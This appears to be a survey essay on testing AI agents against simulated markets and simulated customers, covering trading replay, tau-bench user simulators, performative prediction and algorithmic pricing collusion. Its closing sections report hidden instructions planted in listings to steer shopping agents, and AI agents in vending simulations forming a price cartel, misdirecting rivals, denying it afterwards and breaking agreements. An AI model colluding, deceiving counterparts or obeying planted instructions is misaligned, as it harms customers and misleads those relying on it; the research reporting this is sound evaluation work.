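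Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the networks cannot return to the price from before the metaorder because it is no longer in their context. The AMD metaorder takes about 40,000 messages, while the networks have a context of only 500 or 4,000. The versions with 4,000 did no better, but 4,000 messages cover only a tenth of the metaorder, so this explanation remains untested. The benchmark also covers only one month and one rate of trading.

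A plain replay in the same benchmark produced no identifiable impact, which seems to contradict the excessive impact that Coletta and colleagues found. Order size probably explains the difference. An agent responsible for 70% of trading uses up the recorded offers, while one that adds 10% to the flow of market orders leaves most of them in place. Replay can therefore overstate or understate an agent's impact, depending on how much the agent trades.

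*DiffLOB* (2026) and *FlowLOB* (2026) generate order books for a market condition that the evaluator chooses, such as high volatility or a falling price. This is useful for testing how an agent copes with difficult markets. Both papers use the word "counterfactual", but their simulations don't show whether the agent would have caused the condition, because the evaluator chose it. *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (2026) comes closer to testing impact because it adds artificial orders to the end of a real sequence before making its forecast.

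### A replay with its limits declared

Replay remains common despite these problems, and it can be a reasonable choice. In *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies*, Jerome, Palmer and Savani (2022) point out that a replayed market is perfectly accurate if the agent places no orders. They consider replay defensible when the agent's orders are small, but not when it makes up a large share of trading.

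In *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, an October 2026 study of bitcoin trading, Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia trained agents to sell a larger order of 20 units over at most 50 minutes. At each five-minute step, the agent sold into a recorded book of the ten best bids. The next recorded book then appeared, unchanged by anything the agent had done.

The typical book showed bids for 20.9 units, so the agent was selling almost as much as all the visible buyers wanted. Yet selling everything in the first step cost an average of 0.21 basis points, or 0.0021% of the order's value. The ten bids were very close together in price, and the replay added almost no cost for selling beyond them. One group of trained agents reduced the average cost to 0.01 basis points.

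The researchers do not present this as good trading. They write that such a cost is "attainable only because the replay is frictionless", and they list the lack of price impact first among the study's limitations. They mainly wanted to know whether training gives consistent results across random seeds. In 12 of 100 runs, a standard agent learned never to sell until the test forced it to, and changing how it explored during training eliminated this. Replay is enough to find that failure because it concerns how the agent learns in a fixed environment. The experiment does not show how the agent's sales would affect other bitcoin traders.

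Paper trading, in which an agent receives live prices but places only simulated orders, can reveal software faults and delays. It cannot show how the agent's orders would move prices, because nobody can react to an order that never reaches the exchange, as Ardaiz and colleagues note.

### The price path that nobody sees

Real orders would bring real reactions, but researchers still couldn't compare the result with the same market without those orders. Balch and colleagues raise this objection to their own work: "We can never know how the market would have proceeded without the experimental order".

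The square-root law only partly gets around the problem, because it describes averages over many orders. Investors also choose when to trade. If a fund buys because it expects good news, the price may rise anyway, and the measured impact will include some of that rise. A simulator could match the law and still misjudge the impact of an agent that trades for other reasons, or of an order that arrives when the order book is unusually thin.

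Researchers can at least check whether their method created a pattern in the data. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* inserted impact laws with known exponents into replayed data and recovered them with an error of at most 0.11. It found no law in any of 500 trials where none had been inserted. These results are good evidence that the measurements of the five networks are sound, but they cannot show how a real market would have responded to the same orders.

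In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) ran a similar check on real trades, piecing together likely metaorders from 178 days of anonymous trading in Apple shares. The price moved in the metaorder's direction 86% of the time, but only 51% of the time after he randomly relabelled purchases and sales. The link between trades and prices is therefore real, but some of it could come from news that both makes people buy and raises the price.

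Public data also allow a direct comparison of simulated and real trading. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) groups the trades of an artificial market into stand-in metaorders and finds the square-root law among them, as earlier work did with real trades. But a simulator could pass this test by imitating ordinary trading well and still respond incorrectly to an added order.

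Firms that trade on a real exchange can randomise when or how much they buy. This removes the bias from choosing good moments, but it takes many orders to average out the noise. For a single past order, Leclère and colleagues use a model to reconstruct how the market would have moved without it. They start from the actual trading, including the order, and work out which random candidate events could have produced it. The record shows when each event occurred but not its height, so they draw heights at random from the range consistent with the record. They also redraw the candidates that never became orders, then rerun the market in the model without the agent.

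Repeating this gives a range of possible price paths for that day, which is more specific than a law that describes the average. But the range reflects only uncertainty about the hidden random events, not the possibility that the model is wrong about how traders react. A different model could reconstruct a different baseline from the same trades.

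## Can language models stand in for the people an agent deals with?

When an agent trades shares, other people's reactions reach it as orders with a price and a quantity. A customer's reaction is harder to model because she may answer the agent's question, misunderstand it, complain, give up or agree to something she doesn't want. To continue the conversation past the agent's first reply, evaluators usually have a user simulator write the customer's messages.

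### One retail task, worked through

*τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the company Sierra, is a widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The shop's database lists its customers, products and orders, and the agent can read or change it only through a fixed set of tools. A policy document sets out what the agent may do. The simulator plays the customer using an instruction, hidden from the agent, that describes who she is and what she wants.

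In one task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

The agent sees none of this. It has to find out who she is, look up her order and notice that she can't both return the bottle and exchange the other two items, because the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The return would give her $54.04 back, and the exchange would save her $41.64. If the agent reports both amounts correctly, the simulator should choose the return. The agent then asks her to confirm and changes the order, and the simulator ends the conversation.

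Software scores the result as

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one specified in the task. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the two amounts. Each factor is 0 if its condition isn't met. The conversation can go differently each time, and nobody has to read it to score it.

Suppose the agent also tells Mei that her refund will arrive tomorrow, when it will really take two weeks. The database and both amounts are still right, so the score is 1. A real customer in debt might spend the money before she has it. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can also score 1 when it breaks the shop's policy by making the return without asking for confirmation.

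The score does reflect some harm of this kind. In another task, the customer wants a dimmer lamp, the agent recommends the wrong one, and the simulated customer accepts it without checking. The agent fails because the wrong lamp appears in the database. Bad advice counts against the agent if it changes the order, but not if the customer loses only time, trust or money outside the shop.

Later benchmarks keep the same basic design. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds technical support tasks in which the simulated user can also operate tools. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer makes requests across several service domains, and no human is involved during the test.

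### Real customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could easily mistake this difference of nearly 9 percentage points for an improvement in the agent. The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with real people.

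For the comparison with people, the team ran every task five times with simulated customers and picked 18 tasks, three from each level of success between 0% and 100%. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks with the same agent. The team then calculated

error = Σ w_i |human_i − simulated_i|

where human_i and simulated_i are the agent's success rates at difficulty level i, and w_i is the share of human conversations at that level.

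With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, compared with 50.0% in simulation. These averages are fairly close because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Measured across the levels of success in simulation, the error was 15.1 points.

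Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents' success on hard tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. Some of this pattern may be chance, because the team used the same five simulated runs to sort tasks by difficulty and to measure simulated success rates. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some "0%" tasks would have looked easier even in a second set of simulated runs. When the team instructed the simulator to be less polite and reran it, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

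The differences between groups are harder to explain this way, since everyone drew on the same 18 tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success | Error of the simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
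| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50.0% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rate was 52.1% with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with African American English speakers, although the latter group had only 22 people. An evaluator with only the simulated score could not have told that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

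It is unclear from this study whether dialect itself caused the gap. The team recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, though the gap remained after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

### An easier customer

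Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer across all 165 *τ-bench* tasks, about three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same roles. The agent, GPT-5.2 in both cases, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

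The paper calls this an "easy mode" and attributes it to how the simulated customers talk. The table compares people and GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| With a polite expression such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach or asking for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

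Simulated customers also give information earlier than people do. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, while people put 32% of theirs there. This makes the agent's job easier because the agent has less to ask and fewer chances to misunderstand. In one task, a person and GPT-4o each act as a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The person types only a name and postcode, gets an error, tries a user ID and later isn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o gives its details in full sentences and finishes in three messages, while the person needs eight.

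The evidence that simulated customers push back less is weaker. The paper's examples show this clearly, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the pattern. In one, the agent brings up the wrong flight booking. A person answers "No" and twice repeats that it is the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologises and asks for help. For the overall figures, the researchers counted emotional words, accusations and changes of approach in all messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

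They turned these counts into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely each model's rates match people's. The 31 models scored between 43 and 88, while separate groups of people scored 93.5 when compared with each other. Some models therefore come close to people's overall rates, but this doesn't show that they object at the right moments. The gap is wider for conversational style, where the best model scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

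Language models also rate the agent more favorably than people do. Participants filled in a survey after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the length of the scale. Its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale, but it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on completing the task. Because the conversations were the same, differences in how the agent treated its customers can't explain the gap.

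Better instructions help only partly. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall match with people got worse. Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results when they limited politeness. The error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

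Another approach is to train a model to behave like a user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes models trained on real people's messages to AI assistants. Assistants performed substantially worse with these simulated users, which the survey interprets as a sign that cooperative simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* tested four specialised models and also found that agents succeeded less often, but suggests that this may be because the models were bad at following the customer's instructions. One of them sometimes spoke as if it were the customer service agent. A lower score is therefore not enough to show that a simulator is more realistic.

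### Harms that leave no trace

A test can show an agent's effect on a customer only if the simulated customer reacts as a person would and the evaluator records that reaction. The benchmarks often meet neither condition.

Suppose an agent asks a customer an unclear question. A real customer may misunderstand it, receive the wrong item and spend an evening sorting out the mistake. A simulated customer is given its goal in writing and may answer the question the agent meant to ask. The agent then completes the order, and the test shows no harm because the simulated customer was never confused. Even if it had been confused, *τ-bench* would have given the same score of 1 as long as the order came out right.

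Seshadri and colleagues found signs of this when they reviewed 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated customers, they attributed 48.9% of the failures to the agent and 40.0% to the customer. With human customers, they attributed 24.5% to the agent and 62.2% to the customer. Reviewers may blame a customer for misreading the agent's question even though a clearer question would have prevented the failure. Such failures are rarer in simulation, so a developer has less reason to improve the question.

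The binary score poorly reflects people's experience even when real people play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were nearly the same for both scores.

People's ratings can't simply replace the score, though. A customer may be content because the agent found a good solution that the task's designers hadn't expected, or because she didn't notice that it had charged the wrong card. Surveys are especially poor at measuring whether people were misled, because those who still are can't report it. An evaluator needs the customer's opinion, the actual state of her order and some record of what the agent led her to believe.

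The human participants were also role-playing. The person playing Mei Davis was paid for the time and had no debt to worry about or bottle to return. Real customers may get more annoyed and have more to lose than either study could show.

### Measures beyond task success

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people each do two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They then gave a language model each person's background, habits and personality and had this "digital twin" repeat the tasks on the real site. Both the people and the twins rated their satisfaction, their trust in Rufus and the effort involved, and the team compared what the two groups bought and the steps they took.

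The twins usually matched people on whether to buy, but this was an easy test because all the participants put something in their basket. Only 1.3% of the pairs chose the same product. Their sequences of actions had an average similarity of 0.11, where 1 means identical. Twins also looked at 1.9 recommended products per session, compared with 1.2 for people.

People and their twins did not differ significantly in their ratings of trust, helpfulness and enjoyment, although a study of 40 people could have missed modest differences. The people were more satisfied with the product they chose, so simulated customers do not always give higher ratings. In written comments, some people were frustrated that Rufus got their gender wrong and showed them unsuitable clothes, or that they could see fewer options than in an ordinary search. The twins rarely mentioned frustration. A developer who relied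 on the twins would have estimated average trust reasonably well but learned little about what was bothering people.

An older project, *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024), uses checklists of good and bad outcomes instead of relying on the simulated person's opinion. It has 132 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and finance, each with its own checklist. In one, a person tries to convince a smart-home agent that the smoke in the kitchen isn't a fire. Scenarios like this can include harm to people outside the conversation, such as firefighters called out for nothing. GPT-4o played the user, simulated the agent's tools and graded each conversation.

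The grader checked for five kinds of risk: the outcomes on the checklist, unsafe use of tools, harmful content, harm to society, and violations of law or rights. It counted a conversation as risky if it found any of these, as it did in 62% of conversations with the models of the time. Some simulated users had malicious aims and others were well-meaning but vague. In scenarios adapted from one older set of attacks, letting the user send several messages revealed up to three times as many risks as a single message did.

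Experts checked 100 *HAICOSYSTEM* conversations, and the grader's risk scores had an average correlation of 0.8 with theirs. Reviewers also found the simulated people believable in 92% of a sample. The correlation is useful evidence about the grading, but a believable simulated user may still react differently from a real one. Well-meaning simulated users sometimes helped the agent avoid harm by giving it missing information when it asked. If they do this more readily than real people, as the *τ-bench* studies suggest, *HAICOSYSTEM* will underestimate the risk to ordinary customers. The researchers warn against concluding that simulated users can fully replace people. The project measured whether the agent did something risky, but did not compare the outcome for the people involved with a baseline such as a human adviser.

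### Repeatability, scale and rankings

Simulated users have practical advantages that are hard to get from people. A person who has already returned the water bottle knows the shop's rule the second time, but a simulator can start afresh as often as the evaluator likes. Yao and colleagues used this to measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, they estimate the chance that k attempts would all succeed as

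C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row was about 25%. The customers it would have failed occasionally were therefore spread over many kinds of request. This is good evidence for repeatability, as long as the evaluator keeps the same simulator. Changing it can move the result by 9 points, as *Lost in Simulation* found.

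Low cost is also a strong reason to use simulated people for large tests. In *τ-bench*, the simulated customer cost $0.23 per task in 2024. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of its simulated evaluation at under 3% of the cost of a human one. It used the simulation to compare 18 assistants, twice as many as it had tested with people.

The claim that matters most to developers is that simulation can still rank agents correctly when its success rates are wrong. If b is the amount by which the simulator inflates an agent's score, then for agents A and B

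simulated difference = real difference + (b_A − b_B)

A simulator can still rank two agents correctly if it helps both about equally. But a cooperative simulated customer probably gives more help to the agent that is worse at dealing with confusion. Suppose agent A succeeds with 70% of real people and agent B with 64%, because B asks unclear questions. If simulated customers answer those questions anyway, they might add 10 percentage points to A's score and 18 to B's, putting B ahead by 82% to 80%.

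*SimulatorArena* offers some evidence that replacing people with simulated users partly preserves the ranking of assistants. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or writing, then had GPT-4o play those users. They compared people's ratings of the assistants with a language model's ratings of the simulated conversations. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator had a detailed profile of each user.

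These figures probably overstate how well the simulator ranks assistants. The tutoring correlation covers 27 combinations of assistant and problem difficulty, so some of it may come from harder problems lowering every assistant's ratings. In the writing task, people rated all but two weak models about the same, so there were few clear differences for the simulator to reproduce. The researchers also drew the profiles from the real conversations the simulator was meant to imitate, which a developer with a new product would not have. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that specially trained simulators predict people's ratings in this dataset better than prompted ones. Those simulators rated conversations that people had already had, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would act as customers.

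Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, test more directly whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users' reactions do. They tested six simulators on 351 sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* reproduced the ranking best, but a different one behaved most like the real users. When the researchers told simulated users to favour one agent, the agents' scores and ranks shifted, and three existing methods of grading simulators did not detect the bias. Such a bias could also arise unintentionally, because language models sometimes favour their own output.

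The two *τ-bench* studies can't show whether agents rank the same with real people as with simulated ones, because each had people talk to only one agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also tested a second agent with five of its simulators, and the ranking of simulators by how lifelike they were stayed largely the same. That result doesn't show which agent is better for customers. The paper recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds.

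## What happens when the other actors adapt over time?

Most reactive simulations cover a few seconds of driving or one conversation. They can show a driver braking or a customer objecting, but the simulated actors start afresh in the next run. This makes a test repeatable, but it prevents them from using what they learned about the agent in earlier runs. A real customer who once got a refund by threatening to leave will probably threaten to leave again.

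In the driving notation used earlier, a simulator q moves everyone except the agent. The others respond to the agent's actions, but q itself stays the same however often they meet. Real people learn from experience over months and copy each other. Suppose one customer in a thousand discovers a phrase that always gets a refund, and the number who know it doubles every month. The effect would barely show up in a two-week trial, but after nine months about half of all customers would know the phrase.

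An agent can also change which behaviour is profitable for others. If AI shoppers buy from whichever shop answers first, shops that answer quickly earn more, and the rest have a reason to speed up. A simulator whose shops never change their behaviour would not reveal this, however long it ran. The evaluator needs to add a rule for how shops adapt, but old logs show at best how they adapted to earlier systems.

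### When the data depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes one part of this problem mathematically. In its example, a bank charges higher interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky. The higher payments make those applicants more likely to default, so the prediction helps cause the outcome.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when a model with settings θ is in use. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a data point Z, the performative risk is

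PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this model produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

An evaluator checks for optimality by scoring each candidate model on the data that candidate would itself produce, and checks for stability by scoring all candidates on the data produced by the model in use. Developers who regularly refit a model to recent data are making the second comparison, so if refitting eventually stops changing the model, that model is stable.

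Suppose a payment app will tell customers what tip people usually leave, and θ is the percentage in its message. The message somewhat influences customers, so the average tip is 10 + 0.5θ percent. Before launch there is no message, which we can treat as θ = 0, so the average tip is 10%.

The developer fits the model to these old records by minimising the squared error, which gives the average, θ = 10. In a replay of the old records, the message is right on average. But once customers see it, the average tip rises to 15%. The developer refits to the new data and gets θ = 15, which raises tips again. Each refit follows the rule

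next θ = 10 + 0.5θ

| Round | Message (θ) | Average tip that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 0 | 10% |
| Launch | 10 | 15% |
| First refit | 15 | 17.5% |
| Second refit | 17.5 | 18.75% |
| Third refit | 18.75 | 19.4% |
| In the long run | 20 | 20% |

The distance to 20 halves every time. At θ = 20 the message is accurate and refitting no longer changes it, so this model is stable. It is also optimal. If tips vary around their average by the same amount v whatever the message, then

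PR(θ) = v + (10 + 0.5θ − θ)² = v + (10 − 0.5θ)²

which is lowest at θ = 20.

The app's prediction is now as good as it can be, and customers are tipping twice as much as before. Performative risk measures the model's error, so it doesn't include this effect on customers. Compared with no message, the long-run effect is 10 percentage points, but a trial that ended before the first refit would have measured 5.

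*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework has no case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define an effect against that baseline. The tipping example avoids this problem only by treating sending no message as θ = 0. A message saying that people usually leave nothing would probably have a different effect from no message.

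The old records also contain no information about the 0.5, because θ never varied in them. If the true figure were −1, refitting would never settle. For example, a traffic app might predict a ten-minute delay on a road, so drivers avoid the road and there is no delay. The refitted model then predicts no delay, the drivers return, and the road is delayed again. If the figure were above 1, the predictions would grow without limit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges when the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function is smooth and curved enough.

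Stable and optimal models are not the same in general. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two groups, X = 1 and X = −1, which we can read as riskier and safer borrowers. The model predicts a default rate of 1/2 + θX, while the real rate is

1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the underlying difference between the groups and ε is how strongly predictions affect outcomes. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

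With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model predicts that 75% of the riskier group will default, and 75% do. The optimal model predicts 83%, and about 77% default. Its prediction is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. The exaggerated prediction pushes more of the riskier group into default, which makes the outcomes closer to certain and so easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods for finding the optimum directly. In this example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one would slightly reduce the bank's prediction error but harm its riskier customers by raising their default rate about two percentage points.

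The framework also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever it is in use. Tips in the example rise over time only because the developer keeps refitting the model, while customers follow the same rule throughout. If customers got used to tipping 20% and kept doing so after the message disappeared, D(θ) could not describe their behavior, because θ would return to 0 but the average tip would not return to 10%.

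### Two pricing programs that learn together

When competing firms all use learning software, each program is part of the environment that the others are adapting to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated this with two firms selling similar products. Each firm's program uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table with a value for every price in every situation, and after each sale period it updates one entry:

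new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one, and it does this less often over time.

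The pricing programs did not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate, but their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The researchers interpret this as a learned punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. A test against a competitor with fixed or recorded prices could not have revealed this outcome, because it depends on both programs adapting.

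German petrol stations provide the best-known comparison from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied them after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the team looked for sudden changes in four measures: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to competitors, and the responses to oil prices and to local weather (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two members of the team). The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met that test.

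Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for instance because their local market is changing. The team therefore relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted, which is less likely to reflect local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Margins rose only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did.

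The petrol result does not clearly confirm the simulation, even though competing algorithms raise prices in both, because the simulated programs learned very slowly. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years if a firm changes its price every hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) contrasts this with the couple of years it took in German petrol. The same paper shows that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in some runs, so slow learning in this simulation does not rule out collusion by other software.

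*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes that trying so many random prices to train a pricing program would bankrupt many businesses. A firm would more likely train its program in a simulation first, then use it against competitors it had not trained with.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The pairs settled at an average price of about 1.78, roughly a fifth above the competitive price. The researchers then switched off learning and paired each program with one from another run. The average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13%.

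Calvano and colleagues had also tried new partners, but let the programs keep learning. Profits fell sharply, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. An evaluator could therefore correctly find, for the same software, high prices with the training partner, nearly competitive prices with a new one, and rising prices again if the programs keep learning. Which result is relevant depends on whether the firm lets the program learn after launch and how long its competitors stay the same.

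Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also doubt that the programs learned to punish. In most pairs, a forced price increase set off the same drop and recovery as a price cut, although a rival has no obvious reason to punish an increase. They then calculated that the most profitable plan against each program's partner would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. They think prices stay high because the programs never try these more profitable plans. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) likewise shows that high prices can persist without punishment, and warns that a test for retaliation can miss such cases.

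Clark and Ershov report that where all petrol stations had adopted pricing programs, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut. That could be punishment or simple price matching. So even where simulated and real prices both rise, the reasons may differ. A regulator who broke up pairs of programs might stop the rise in one case but not the other.

The size of the simulated effect also depends on details the experimenter chooses. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 100 prices instead of 15 without changing the training time, the average price fell from 64% to 24% of the way to the monopoly level. Most of this research involves two identical firms running the same algorithm, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) observes, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.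 The petrol study can't show whether real competitors resemble these simulations, because nobody outside the companies knows which software each station runs.

Calvano and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and it succeeded as one by showing that programs can reach high prices without an agreement. Assad's team later published evidence that something similar may happen at petrol stations. The earlier work gave no basis for predicting a 40% rise in margins or how long it would take.

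### Markets of language-model agents

A language-model agent can start trading without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. Each buying agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and the simulations had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

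They measured each customer's benefit as

U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The team set V to twice the average price of the items. A customer might want a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Her order is worth $22, so if the agent buys it for $10 she gains $12. If the restaurant has no live music, she loses $10. Consumer welfare is the total for all customers.

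The best agents came close to the highest possible welfare when the search gave them the three most suitable businesses. With an ordinary text search they did worse, but most of the commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

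The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepting the third. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though it was only 4.5-fold in one of the milder cases, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

Bansal and colleagues expect such a bias to make businesses compete on speed instead of price or quality. Their experiment could not test this because, as they note, nobody in the market learned from earlier sales. A restaurant that lost every order by answering second did not try to answer faster. If restaurants could adapt, they might all become equally fast, so that speed no longer decided who got the order. They might also spend less on food to pay for faster software. The welfare measured in the static market doesn't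 show which would happen.

The measure also leaves out the effect on restaurants. If a restaurant lowers its price by a dollar, the measure counts the customer's gain but not the restaurant's loss. This is reasonable for judging how well an agent serves its own customer, but businesses are among the other actors too, and an evaluator would need to add up their profits separately.

The simulated businesses also couldn't improve their tricks. The researchers wrote several themselves, such as fake awards and hidden instructions telling the shopping agent which business to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them, while some weaker models sent all their payments to the dishonest business. A real business could keep changing its description until sales rose, so resisting a fixed set of tricks is only a first check.

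### Vending machines that agree on prices

Vending-Bench, created by Andon Labs, lasts long enough for agents to respond to each other's past behaviour. In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with unreliable suppliers and refund requests. The score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs based some of these difficulties on its experience running real vending machines. In Arena, the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

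Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a contest in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it months later in the simulation. A test that covered only one sale could not have shown these behaviours.

Agents can also break their agreements. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin on each bottle for the chance to take their customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*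 (2026) adds that the models wrote to each other under pseudonyms, so they may not have known which models they were dealing with.

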